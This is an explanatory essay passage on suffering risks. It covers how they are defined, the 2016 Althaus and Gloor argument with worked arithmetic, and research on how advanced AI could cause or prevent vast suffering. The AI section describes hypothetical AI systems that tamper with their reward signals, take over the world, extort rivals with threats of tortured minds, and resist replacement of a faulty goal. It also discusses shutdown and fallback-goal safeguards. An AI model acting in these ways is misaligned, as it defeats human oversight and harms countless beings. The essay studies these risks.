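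His headache example is a good objection to the 2016 wording, but Daniel, Sotala and Gloor had already dealt with it in 2017 by adding "severe". The concern about priorities is a better reason to change the benchmark itself. With a fixed benchmark, an altruist can tell whether an event is enormous by historical standards, but not whether it is a large part of the problem they are trying to solve.

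### Is the new wording clear?

The new definition also has problems, some of which a reader raised when the institute announced it. The phrase "significant relative to expected future suffering" can mean at least three things.

On one reading, an s-risk is an event that would raise expected suffering well above its present level. This gives a strange result when a terrible event is almost certain. Suppose an event would create 10³⁰ unhappy beings and has a probability of 99.9999999 per cent. Nearly all of that suffering is already part of the expected total, so if the event happened, the total would rise by only about a billionth. One of the worst events imaginable would therefore not be an s-risk.

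On a more sensible reading, an event is an s-risk if the difference in suffering between the future with it and the future without it is large relative to expected suffering. The near-certain catastrophe then counts, as it should. Alternatively, one could compare the suffering from the event with the suffering expected from all other causes, which the reader thought might be more intuitive.

On these readings, whether something is an s-risk can depend on unrelated events. Suppose one event would create 10²⁵ unhappy beings, and the only other danger is a catastrophe that would create 10³⁵. If the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹², it contributes 10²³ to expected suffering, so the smaller event is significant by comparison. If new evidence raises that probability to 10⁻⁶, the catastrophe contributes 10²⁹, which is ten thousand times the smaller event's 10²⁵. The smaller event then stops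 being an s-risk, even though nothing about it has changed. The reader conceded that whether this is a defect depends on one's perspective. This dependence on other events suits a term for setting priorities but is odd in a term for a kind of event.

The new test can also be too easy to pass. If only a thousand unhappy beings were expected in the future, an event that created a thousand more would be significant by comparison. The word "cosmically" presumably rules this out, but the institute explains only "significant" and gives no minimum amount of suffering.

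### Does the essay's example still work?

The edited essay still classifies as an s-risk the event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings alongside 10³⁵ happy ones. The event clearly met the original definition, but whether it meets the new one depends on how much suffering to expect from everything else, which the example does not specify.

The essay does offer a way to estimate it. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expect a million times as much happiness as suffering in the future, and they consider this far too optimistic. Suppose the optimists are right, and suppose there is a one in ten chance of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings. That future alone contributes 10³⁴ happy beings to the expected total, so expected suffering is equivalent to at least

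10³⁴ ÷ 10⁶ = 10²⁸ unhappy beings

The event in the example would then make up at most a thousandth of expected suffering. If Althaus and Gloor are right that the ratio is too optimistic, its share would be even smaller.

The example could still be consistent with the definition if a future with 10³⁵ happy beings were much less likely than one in ten, or if most of the expected suffering were beyond anyone's influence and so did not count. The essay does not strictly contradict itself, but its example no longer clearly illustrates its definition. Most likely, Althaus and Gloor wrote the example for the old test and nobody revised it when the definition changed.

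S-risks were still not a subclass of existential risks under the new definition. If people expected only about 10²⁵ unhappy beings from all other causes, the event in the example would double the expected total and still qualify as an s-risk. But it would reduce the value of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings by only a negligible fraction.

### The wording in use in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the new definition in its essay, in Daniel's notes and in its introductory guide. In the guide, DiGiovanni quotes the phrase "cosmically significant amounts" and credits it to "Althaus and Gloor 2016", so a reader could easily assume that the wording dates from 2016.

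Elsewhere the comparison with Earth's history is still standard. Wikipedia's entry *Risk of astronomical suffering* used it in March 2026, and the LessWrong wiki used it in August 2026 with the word "intense" added. In March 2025 the EA Forum's *S-risk* page mentioned only "suffering on an astronomical scale" and listed the topic under existential risk.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also used the old comparison in its profile of s-risks, as it stood in October 2025, while noting that several definitions were in use. How likely it considered s-risks depended heavily on the definition. It thought the future would very likely contain some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far. But it thought an outcome worse than extinction, which is what people often mean by an s-risk, was much less likely than extinction itself.

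## What case did the 2016 "neglected priority" essay make?

Althaus and Gloor argued that people who care about the long-term future should put more effort into preventing s-risks. They opened their essay by arguing that humanity's future could take forms other than extinction or utopia. Humanity could survive in a world full of suffering, and extinction could leave more or less suffering behind depending on how it happened. They argued that if one gives suffering special weight, making survival more likely may even do harm. They also thought that their peers underestimated future suffering, and that preventing it was feasible and badly neglected.

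The institute's later edits seem to have changed the definition much more than the argument. A reader who disputed the old definition quoted the paragraph after it, which appears word for word in the Center on Long-Term Risk's current text. The part of the tenth footnote that Althaus quoted in 2017 is also unchanged. There is less evidence about the original wording of the later sections.

### Buying lottery tickets

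Althaus and Gloor argued that work on extinction risk makes it more likely that there will be a future, but often does little to improve it. They compared this work to "buying lottery tickets over the distribution of possible futures". Someone who only makes survival more likely buys more tickets but can't choose which kind. A tiny share of the tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards. Other good tickets contain vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, a little like Omelas, the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale.

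Althaus and Gloor argue that reducing extinction risk is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than that person's exchange rate, meaning the amount of happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering.

The rule follows from simple arithmetic. Let H be the happiness and S the suffering that a person expects if humanity survives, and let k be the exchange rate, the units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. If extinction counts as zero, the value of survival is

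H − kS

This is positive only when H ÷ S is greater than k. Suppose that four people all expect 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering:

| Exchange rate | Value of the average future | Making survival more likely is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 100 − 1 = 99 | good |
| 10 to 1 | 100 − 10 = 90 | good |
| 100 to 1 | 100 − 100 = 0 | neutral |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | bad |

All four agree about what will happen, but raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.9 units to the person with a rate of 10 to 1 and −9 units to the person with a rate of 1,000 to 1. If the forecast were more optimistic, with an expected ratio of 1,000,000 to 1, the person with the 1,000 to 1 rate would value the average future at 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000 and should want humanity to survive. An optimistic enough forecast would persuade anyone except someone who thinks that no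 amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering.

Expected happiness can also far exceed expected suffering when most possible futures are bad. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. One is a utopia with 10,000 units of happiness, and each of the other 99 contains one unit of suffering and no happiness. The expected happiness is 100 and the expected suffering is 0.99, a ratio of about 101 to 1. Althaus and Gloor made a milder version of this point in a footnote. They thought that most of the expected happiness came from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it, so the median future was less likely to be good than the average suggested.

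The essay advised people with suffering-focused values to spend less on tickets and more on making sure that as few tickets as possible contained "(astronomically) unpleasant surprises". It also advised them to cooperate closely with people who work on extinction risk.

### Where the rule needs adjusting

Few real projects change the chance of survival and nothing else, as Althaus and Gloor acknowledged. Greater global stability, for instance, would plausibly make the future both more likely and better. Take the person with an exchange rate of 1,000 to 1, and suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. A peace agreement raises this to 81 per cent and also cuts the suffering in the future by 5 per cent, from 1 unit to 0.95. The expected value changes from

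0.80 × (100 − 1,000) = −720

to

0.81 × (100 − 950) = −688.5

So even someone who thinks survival is bad on average should support the agreement.

Disaster shelters could have the opposite effect. They might help humanity survive, but Althaus and Gloor suggested that a civilisation rebuilding after a catastrophe might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than the present one. If the rebuilt civilisation's ratio of happiness to suffering were only 5 to 1, the person with an exchange rate of 10 to 1 should oppose the shelters while supporting most other work on extinction risk.

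The Sentience Institute has published a similar argument, which distinguishes "population risks" (risks to the number of individuals in the long-term future) from "quality risks" (risks to how good or bad their lives are). According to this argument, humanity should make sure that the future would be worth living in before colonising the universe.

The rule also simplifies by counting extinction as zero, even if it leaves suffering behind. Suppose a hostile AI would kill everyone and then cause two units of suffering, twice as much as a human future would. The person with a rate of 1,000 to 1 values that outcome at −2,000 and survival at −900, so they should want to prevent this extinction, although the rule implies otherwise.

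A ratio of 100 to 1 also means little until somebody specifies how much happiness and how much suffering each count as one unit. Althaus and Gloor admitted this, and for their forecasts they used a convention that treats extreme happiness as about as good as extreme suffering is bad.

Althaus later named the two numbers in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. The N-ratio is a person's exchange rate, and the E-ratio is the balance of good and bad they expect. He proposed measuring N-ratios with questions such as how many people would have to live in a utopia before you would create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. He expected the answers to depend on the wording and on the kind of suffering. An imaginary respondent called Anna wants many years of a flourishing life in return for one minute of torture, but would accept a week of depression for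 one good hour, so she may not have a single exchange rate.

Althaus suggested testing this by giving a few hundred effective altruists thirty such dilemmas. If people who demanded a lot of happiness in the first fifteen also tended to demand a lot in the other fifteen, the idea of a general exchange rate would be useful. He granted that many respondents would pull their numbers "out of thin air", but thought this was often better than pulling the whole decision out of thin air.

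He later worked on related experiments. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, run partly to find out whether people weigh happiness and suffering equally. According to a commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about the research, participants gave suffering more weight. The commenter doubted that philosophers should defer to participants' judgments, because they also thought it could be good to add unhappy lives if this raised the average. The finding gives some support to exchange rates above 1 to 1, but that range includes both 2 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, for which the essay's rule can give opposite answers.

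A deeper objection is that nobody should decide such a question by expected value. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argued that exposing people to a risk of extreme harm is especially hard to justify when they have not consented and others would benefit. A driver may speed a little to get an injured stranger to hospital, but may not endanger pedestrians just to heighten a passenger's pleasure. In the lottery of futures, too, the people who would suffer in a bad future are probably not those who would have been happy in a good one. Knutsson concluded that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not also increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

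On this view, a high ratio of happiness to suffering does not settle the question, even for someone with a low exchange rate. However, the view treats people who help humanity survive as if they had imposed whatever harm later generations suffer, which is debatable when those generations make their own choices. Knutsson also doubts that positive well-being exists, but he did not base his analysis on this.

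### Why people might underestimate future suffering

Althaus and Gloor thought it correct to assume that the future's ratio of happiness to suffering would be above one, and "plausibly quite a bit larger than that", if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. Most people want more happiness and less suffering, and technology has already improved many human lives. But they thought that good intentions did not guarantee good results, and that technology had on balance made things worse for the animals humans use, above all through factory farming.

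The essay attributed part of the greater optimism among its authors' peers to psychology. People tend to avoid thinking about horrible things. Optimism bias leads them, even without evidence, to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance and severity of bad ones. Wishful thinking makes them overestimate the probability of outcomes they want.

Some of the psychological factors affect people's motivation more than their forecasts. Preventing dystopias requires regularly thinking about vast amounts of suffering, which is demotivating and can lead to depression, while working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to the wish to survive and to protect one's family. The victims of an s-risk would live in the distant future and might be small or unusual minds that arouse little empathy. These factors could explain why few people work on s-risks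 even if everybody judges their probability correctly. Althaus and Gloor did not think this made the motives for pursuing utopia or preventing extinction misguided.

Biases can also lead people to overestimate s-risks. Horrifying scenarios are vivid and easy to remember, so someone who has spent years listing them may come to think they are more likely than they are. People who choose to study suffering may already be unusually pessimistic, and their careers give them a reason to think the subject important. If dwelling on suffering can cause depression, as Althaus and Gloor warned, it could also make a researcher's forecasts more pessimistic.

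People can know that a bias exists without knowing how large it is. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 to 1 who expects a ratio of 1,000 to 1 might discover that optimism had inflated the expected ratio tenfold. After correcting it to 100 to 1, they would still favour work on extinction risk.

### Many unlikely scenarios

Althaus and Gloor argued that their prediction of astronomical suffering was disjunctive, meaning that it would come true if any one of many things happened. This was their answer to readers who might dismiss each particular scenario as far-fetched. For instance, a powerful AI without compassion would need to find only one way of furthering its goals that involved vast suffering. They cited evolution as a weak precedent, because natural selection is not guided by welfare and it produced wild animals that suffer in enormous numbers.

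People are bad at judging such combinations. In the disjunction fallacy, someone rates a whole set of possibilities as less likely than one of its members. For example, they might think rain on Saturday is more likely than rain at some point during the weekend. Althaus and Gloor took the idea from a 1993 psychology paper by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter. People may make this mistake because they start from the low probability of each part and do not adjust upwards enough, or because they find some of the parts hard to imagine.

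If there are 20 independent scenarios and each has a probability of 3 per cent, the probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 per cent

If 20 independent scenarios each have a probability of 0.01 per cent, however, the chance that at least one occurs is only about 0.2 per cent. A long list makes a disaster likely only if the individual probabilities are reasonably high, and the essay does not estimate them.

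The scenarios are not independent. Many of them require that computer programs can suffer, and most require a civilisation that spreads into space. If all 20 depended on one condition with a probability of 5 per cent, each could still have a probability of 3 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens could not be more than 5 per cent. The true figure would probably lie between 5 per cent and the figure for independent scenarios, because the scenarios do not all depend on the same thing. For example, humans could spread wild animals to other planets even if no program can suffer.

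This objection matters less for the exchange-rate rule, which uses expected amounts of suffering. Expected amounts add up whether or not the scenarios are linked. If each of the 20 scenarios has a probability of 3 per cent and would cause one unit of suffering, the expected total is

20 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.6 units

in both cases. With linked scenarios, there is a smaller chance of any disaster but a larger chance of several at once. Yet this calculation needs the size of each disaster as well as its probability, and a single scenario that is a million times worse than the others could easily outweigh them all. The disjunctive argument is therefore a good reason not to dismiss s-risks because each story sounds strange, but it gives little idea of how much suffering to expect.

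### The million-to-one estimate

The million-to-one forecast that Althaus and Gloor rejected came from private conversations with unnamed "notable effective altruists". They argued that such an extreme forecast would need an enormous amount of evidence, and that anyone who took seriously the chance of being wrong about the future should move back towards an even balance.

A small calculation supports them. Suppose that someone is 99 per cent confident in a forecast of one unit of happiness and a millionth of a unit of suffering. They give the remaining 1 per cent to a future with half a unit of each. The expected amounts are

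happiness: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995

suffering: 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

and the ratio falls from 1,000,000 to 1 to about 199 to 1. A doubt of 1 per cent is thus enough to turn a person with an exchange rate of 1,000 to 1 from a supporter of extinction-risk work into an opponent.

Unexpected things can also be good. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, noted that life on Earth seems to produce pain and pleasure at a very low density compared with what future technology might allow. Suppose the forecaster moves another 1 per cent to a future with a thousand units of happiness. The ratio rises to about 2,200 to 1. If they then move 1 per cent to a future with a thousand units of suffering, it drops to about 1.1 to 1. The ratio depends almost entirely on guesses about extreme and unlikely futures, for which there is hardly any evidence.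 That is a strong reason to distrust the million-to-one estimate, and a reason to distrust any confident claim that the ratio is low.

Later writers on s-risks have also rejected the estimate. Tobias Baumann, answering readers' questions in *AMA Tobias Baumann, Center for Reducing Suffering*, reported that many people who prioritize suffering accept some arguments for optimism, but not a ratio of "1000000 to 1". He guessed that disagreements about values mattered more than those about the future, because people converge somewhat more on factual questions.

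### Accidental happiness

Processes that operate without regard to suffering presumably operate without regard to happiness too, so they might create both by accident. Shulman had argued that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Knutsson (2017) challenged that claim, though he accepted that it might be possible to create beings who feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can.

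Althaus and Gloor dealt with the problem in their tenth footnote. They admitted that many of their sources of suffering could "symmetrically" lead to unintended pleasure, and mentioned "happy subroutines", programs that enjoy their work. One of their two replies was that people who care at least somewhat more about suffering than pleasure would still expect a net loss. For example, if 50 units of each arise by accident, someone who gives suffering three times the weight of pleasure counts the result as 50 − 150 = −100.

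This reply is correct but limited, because it assumes that the reader already gives suffering more weight than happiness. For a reader who weighs the two equally, the result is exactly zero. The reply also does not help show that people have underestimated how much suffering there will be.

The other reply is that the things people value highly are complex and fragile, while severe suffering is comparatively simple. So of all the ways to arrange matter, far fewer would contain something people value highly than something they find terrible. Althaus and Gloor used the example of a Boltzmann brain, a mind that random fluctuations assemble for a moment. Many people would not care much whether such a brain felt a few seconds of bliss, since the bliss would have no connection to a life or to anything the brain wanted, but they might care a great deal if it were in agony.

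That intuition is plausible, but people who value pleasure for its own sake do not share it. For them, the few seconds of bliss have full value, and the asymmetry largely disappears. Even people who share the intuition cannot infer a probability from the number of possible arrangements without knowing how the arrangements come about. Animals evolved both pain and pleasure because each influences behaviour, not through a random selection of arrangements of matter. An AI that used similar signals to train its programs might also produce both.

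### Are bad futures easier to avoid?

At an exchange rate of 1 to 1 and a ratio above one, the rule favours extinction-risk work, so Althaus and Gloor needed another argument to persuade people with ordinary utilitarian values. They conceded that if people who want more happiness and less suffering control the future, the happiness those people could create would probably outweigh the suffering anyone could prevent now. They called this a "valid concern", but thought that tractability and neglectedness might still favour preventing suffering.

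The essay argued that reducing s-risks is tractable because steering away from the worst outcomes "could arguably be easier" than achieving a very good future, which requires getting many things right. It compared creating vast happiness without also causing vast suffering to hitting "a bulls-eye in the space of all possible outcomes". In AI safety, it favoured working first on ways to make the worst failures less likely.

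The bullseye comparison is persuasive about how hard utopia is. If a good future depends on ten independent conditions and each has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

But most of the other 89 per cent could be empty or mediocre futures rather than terrible ones. If terrible futures are only a small share of the total, there is less to gain from avoiding them, however easy they are to avoid.

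The claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument about many unlikely scenarios. If vast suffering can arise in 20 unrelated ways, each with a probability of 3 per cent, then ruling out one of them lowers the overall probability only from about 46 to 44 per cent. An intervention that made future decision-makers more compassionate or less prone to conflict might reduce many of the risks together. Althaus and Gloor wrote of steering away from whole "classes" of bad outcomes, so they probably had something like this in mind, but they did not estimate how much anyone could achieve.

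The size of the advantage needed depends on a person's values. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 to 1 counts one unit of suffering as cancelling out ten units of happiness. If they expect 100 units of happiness and one unit of suffering if humanity survives, they value survival at 90 units of happiness. Increasing the chance of survival by 1 per cent of its current level is then worth 0.9 units, while cutting the suffering by 1 per cent is worth 0.1. A donation to s-risk work must therefore achieve a proportional change nine times as large to do as much good as a donation that improves the chance of survival. For someone with an exchange rate of 1 to 1, the change must be ninety-nine times as large.

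The organisation's view later became more guarded. DiGiovanni suggested in his introductory guide that s-risks "might be generally more solvable than other long-term priorities, though this is unclear". He added that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which makes preventing them less valuable to people who expect a very good future.

### The only organisation in the field

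According to Althaus and Gloor, the institute was the only organisation that had made s-risks its main focus. (In the current text, the claim is about the Center on Long-Term Risk.) They inferred that several easy opportunities probably remained, so a little more research might do an unusual amount of good. In a footnote they credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute with "significant effort" on s-risks, and acknowledged a particular debt to Shulman and Bostrom. They still thought s-risks received only a very small share of the work on the long-term future.

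An extra 100,000 Swiss francs would have increased the institute's 2016 budget from the Effective Altruism Foundation by about 23 per cent. Figures like this make neglected causes attractive, but that budget excludes work at other institutes, and extra resources are useful only if they achieve something. A field can be small because nobody has noticed it, which was Althaus and Gloor's explanation, or because the people who noticed it could not find anything useful to do. In 2016 the institute had little evidence to show which explanation was right.

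The essay still includes the claim to be the only such organisation, but this is now out of date. DiGiovanni's guide refers readers who want career advice to either the Center on Long-Term Risk or the Center for Reducing Suffering. Outside interest has also grown. According to the EA Forum page on s-risks, 80,000 Hours rated them a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that closer study might place them among the world's most pressing problems.

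## How did the institute connect s-risks with artificial intelligence?

The institute's researchers thought that advanced AI could cause s-risks or prevent them, and they explained why in two papers. Gloor wrote the first, a report on AI safety, in June 2016, three months before the essay that introduced the short form "s-risk". He wrote the second, a longer paper, with Sotala, and the journal *Informatica* published it in December 2017. It reused much of the report's account of how AI could produce suffering.

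The institute at first focused on whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. Gloor came to think that this question might matter less than it had seemed, because AI safety includes many kinds of work with different effects. He pointed out that if an AI escaped control and destroyed humanity, the amount of suffering afterwards could still vary enormously. The AI might leave a galaxy without any minds in it, or fill the galaxy with machines that can feel pain.

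### Three kinds of failure

Gloor sorted bad outcomes by how much control the builders of the first superintelligence have over its goals:

| Outcome | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI gone bad | The AI has exactly the goals its builders wanted, but those goals are bad | Religious fanatics build an AI that punishes sinners |
| Near miss | The builders want a good outcome but make a mistake | The AI fills the universe with human-like beings in conditions that make them miserable |
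| Uncontrolled AI | The AI has goals that nobody intended | The AI builds workers that suffer, because they are useful |

A near miss in controlling an AI could cause more suffering than a complete loss of control. An uncontrolled AI probably has goals unrelated to sentient beings, so it would create them only as a means to something else. A nearly controlled AI may try to create as many of them as possible, and any mistake about what is good for them would affect them all.

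Sotala and Gloor discussed a similar danger, using Bostrom's term "flawed realisation". Some researchers hope to build AI that learns human values from human behaviour and opinions, but people have held values that led to a great deal of pain. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it could cause "improper" sexual dreams, which they thought were more important to avoid than the pain. An AI that gave such values too much weight might create a society that most people today would find horrifying.

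Even an AI that wants happiness could cause vast suffering if it is in a hurry. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space costs 10¹⁴ potential lives. Suppose that it would take one extra day to design space-settling robots that cannot suffer. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the delay would cost

86,400 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ lives

An AI that took the estimate literally, and counted one miserable robot as cancelling out one happy life, would build a billion billion miserable robots rather than wait. Gloor thought that an AI willing to compromise with people who prioritise suffering might avoid most of this harm. He suggested that it would give up no more than 15 per cent of the happy minds it could have created, but gave no calculation.

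He also considered an AI whose builders tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. If one person in 100,000 is a sadist, a population of eight billion would include 80,000 sadists, each with at least a planet.

### Programs that suffer

The "suffering subroutines" on Tomasik's 2011 list became the institute's main example of how an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering. The argument is that an AI with almost any ambitious goal could achieve more of it with more resources, so it would have a reason to expand into space. Expansion would require a huge workforce of robots and programs that learn from mistakes and avoid damage. Pain serves this purpose in animals, and the fact that it evolved suggests that it may be one of the simplest solutions. An AI whose goals gave no weight to suffering would use pain if it were even slightly more efficient than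 the alternatives.

These workers would not necessarily feel any happiness to balance the pain. Sotala and Gloor drew on a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage people to play, explore and make friends, which builds skills and resources for later. An AI in full control of its workers would want them to react to danger but might have little use for their friendships. This partly answers the objection that accidental happiness could be as common as accidental suffering. However, it extends a theory about human emotions to machines, and rewards might train an AI's workers just as well.

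The argument depends mainly on how complex a mind must be to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create enormous numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, such suffering would be rarer. Gloor acknowledged that evolution's example is also weak evidence, since an engineer can use designs that evolution never reached.

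In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala hoped that it may be possible to build minds that detect damage without suffering, since people with a condition called pain asymbolia notice pain but are not distressed by it. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he is right, an AI indifferent to suffering would choose such a design only if it worked at least as well as the alternatives.

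### Simulated minds

Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for another possibility, in which an AI runs simulations so detailed that the simulated people are conscious. It might put them in various situations to study human psychology and then delete them. To estimate how common alien civilisations are, an AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets, including all the animals that starve or are eaten.

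One complete simulation of life on Earth would contain roughly as much suffering as Earth's actual history, if the simulated animals can suffer. A thousand such simulations would contain a thousand times as much, which is enough for an s-risk by the original definition. But an AI might be able to answer the same question with a rough model that leaves out the inner lives of individual animals and takes much less computation.

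Gloor suggested, following an idea of Shulman's, that AIs with modest goals might run more of these simulations than AIs with unlimited ones. He compared a "paperclip maximiser", whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe. If each controlled a million stars, the maximiser would lose paperclips whenever it used a star for something else, so it would keep its simulations to a minimum. The protector would need very little to guard its paperclip and could use the remaining stars to investigate every conceivable threat.

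This suggests that the AI with the more modest goal could cause more suffering. Gloor added in a footnote that protectors might also be easier to bargain with. They might agree to make paperclips for a maximiser in return for some benefit, which would leave them fewer resources for simulations.

### War and threats

Gloor mentioned in 2016 that uncontrolled AIs from different civilisations might eventually meet in space and fight over resources. His later paper with Sotala added the possibility of extortion. If one superintelligence cares about suffering and another does not, the indifferent one can threaten to create billions of tortured minds unless its rival gives up some territory. If the rival refuses, the indifferent AI may carry out the threat to make its future threats credible.

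A threat to create suffering works only because the victim cares about suffering, so compassion makes an AI a better target. Suffering is a side effect when an AI builds workers that suffer or runs simulations for research, but an AI that carries out a threat creates suffering on purpose, even if it does not value suffering in itself.

Extortion was one item on a list in 2017, but the main subjects of the institute's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, now include conflict between AI systems and traits such as spitefulness and sadism in language models. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* described its main concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflicts between advanced AI systems.

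### Fail-safe measures

Gloor called a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering an AI causes when control of it fails. He expected designing such measures to be easier than building an AI that gets everything right, because they only have to rule out the worst outcomes. For a good outcome, the right people must build the first superintelligence, know which values it should have, work out how to give it those values, and protect it against errors that are hard to foresee.

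One of his proposals was to solve the problems behind the worst near misses before making other progress in AI safety. The following figures, which are only an illustration, show why the order matters:

| Outcome | Suffering | Probability now | Probability after more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI | 1 unit | 70% | 60% |
| Near miss | 50 units | 5% | 10% |
| Success | 0 units | 25% | 30% |

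The research makes success more likely, but expected suffering rises from

0.70 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.2

to

0.60 × 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 5.6

because some of the AIs that would have been out of control are now nearly under control. If researchers had first made near misses no worse than uncontrolled AI, expected suffering after the same progress would be only 0.7. Gloor therefore wanted researchers to compare methods of giving an AI its values by how badly each could fail, as well as by how likely each was to succeed.

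He also proposed identifying which approach to building AI would cause the most suffering if control failed, and developing ways to interrupt or shut down such AI. His main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward signal. A program that learned to tamper with the signal could give itself the maximum reward for ever. It might still take over the world to protect the signal, and would then resemble the paperclip protector, with vast resources to spare. Gloor warned that safety researchers working on such systems must take care not to speed up their development.

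Other proposals aim to limit the damage if an AI escapes control. An AI could have a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. Gloor admitted that people with different values might not agree on the tests, and that making sure the backup took over at the right moment would be difficult. An AI might also try to stop the backup from replacing a faulty main goal, since the AI would then achieve less of that main goal.

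Backup goals only help if builders include them, so for less cautious projects Gloor suggested "dummy goals" to use while testing early systems. A dummy goal should be easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress with it, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. Researchers might adopt such a goal for convenience even if they thought the danger was remote. Gloor did not give an example of one.

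Sotala and Gloor kept the backup goal in their 2017 paper, calling it a "fallback goal". They warned that if this goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences could control the AI by threatening to cause suffering. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* mentions a later idea, "surrogate goals", which give an AI something harmless to care about so that threats are aimed at that instead. It does not count surrogate goals as a fail-safe measure when they are part of an AI that already has the right values, because nothing has failed.

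The 2017 paper also includes Yudkowsky's proposal for keeping AI designs far away from those that could cause a fate worse than death. Suppose an AI gives every possible future a score, V, for how well it satisfies human values. If a programming error made it maximise −V instead, it would aim for the future that people would hate most. An AI that has never learned the full list of human values could not identify that future, but it would also have less information about how to create a very good one.

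The subtitle of Gloor's report was originally "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention" and is now "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". The copy with the new subtitle bears the name Center on Long-Term Risk, so it must date from March 2020 or later, although the report's page gives July 2016 as the date of the last update. The abstract and the proposals are the same in both versions. The new subtitle suits them better, because Gloor called his ideas preliminary and did not compare them in detail with the institute's other options.

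### A shared interest in preventing s-risks

According to Sotala and Gloor, a risk deserves attention if its outcome would be bad enough, if it is reasonably likely, and if people can do something about it. They began with how bad an s-risk would be. Many people think some fates are worse than death. In one study of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority considered incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients had not necessarily experienced these conditions, but some people who do live with severe illness choose euthanasia where it is legal.

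Sotala and Gloor argued that a whole civilisation could also suffer fates worse than death. They drew a small version of Bostrom's grid and filled in the column he had left empty. For one person, the "hellish" outcome is long torture followed by death, and for the world it is a "global hellscape".

They then considered how different moral theories would judge such outcomes. Classical utilitarians regard 10²⁰ miserable lives as being as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. They would prefer to avoid any suffering, but might accept a galaxy of miserable people if that made several hundred happy galaxies possible. Prioritarians, who think it matters more to help people the worse off they are, would be more reluctant. Someone who believes in rights could object that minds trapped in extreme suffering have no real freedom. Even people who care mainly about achievement or satisfying preferences would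 find little of value in such a world.

People with very different values therefore all have some reason to prevent s-risks, but this doesn't mean they should give them equal priority. Their differences matter when reducing one risk increases another. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala imagined that some other technology was about to wipe out humanity and that only an untested AI could stop it. People who fear extinction most might switch the AI on because they would otherwise die anyway, while people who fear s-risks most might refuse because the AI could cause something worse. Sotala doubted that philosophers would ever settle such disagreements to everyone's satisfaction. He and Gloor recommended looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, or that reduce both.

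### How superintelligence could prevent suffering

Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a civilisation advanced enough to settle space could probably also make its members' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor replied that people do not always use technology this way. Better ships made possible a slave trade that carried nearly 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, and modern farming produces meat from tens of billions of animals a year, many kept in terrible conditions.

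Competition could also cause suffering that almost nobody wants. Suppose companies can copy human minds onto computers and use them as workers, and anxious workers are slightly more productive than contented ones. A company that keeps its workers happy then loses business to one that does not. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but his forecast depends on happiness being good for business.

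Some people might cause suffering for fun. In many computer games a player kills thousands of simulated opponents. If future games used opponents that can suffer, a million players who each killed 5,000 of them would have five billion victims.

A superintelligence could prevent all of this if it became what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-maker with power over the whole world. It could ban cruel games and stop companies from competing at the expense of their workers. Sotala and Gloor thought a world government might do the same but was unlikely to arise soon. They therefore recommended general work on aligning AI with human values, since most people do not want others to suffer.

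Nobody could correct a singleton that had the wrong values. Suppose a future would contain 10 units of suffering without a superintelligence, none with a good one, and 50 with a bad one. Building a superintelligence would then reduce expected suffering only if the chance of a bad one were below 20 per cent. General alignment research could lower that chance, but Gloor had warned in 2016 that it could also make near misses more likely. The later paper does not explain how large this danger is compared with the benefits.

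### Are s-risks as likely as extinction?

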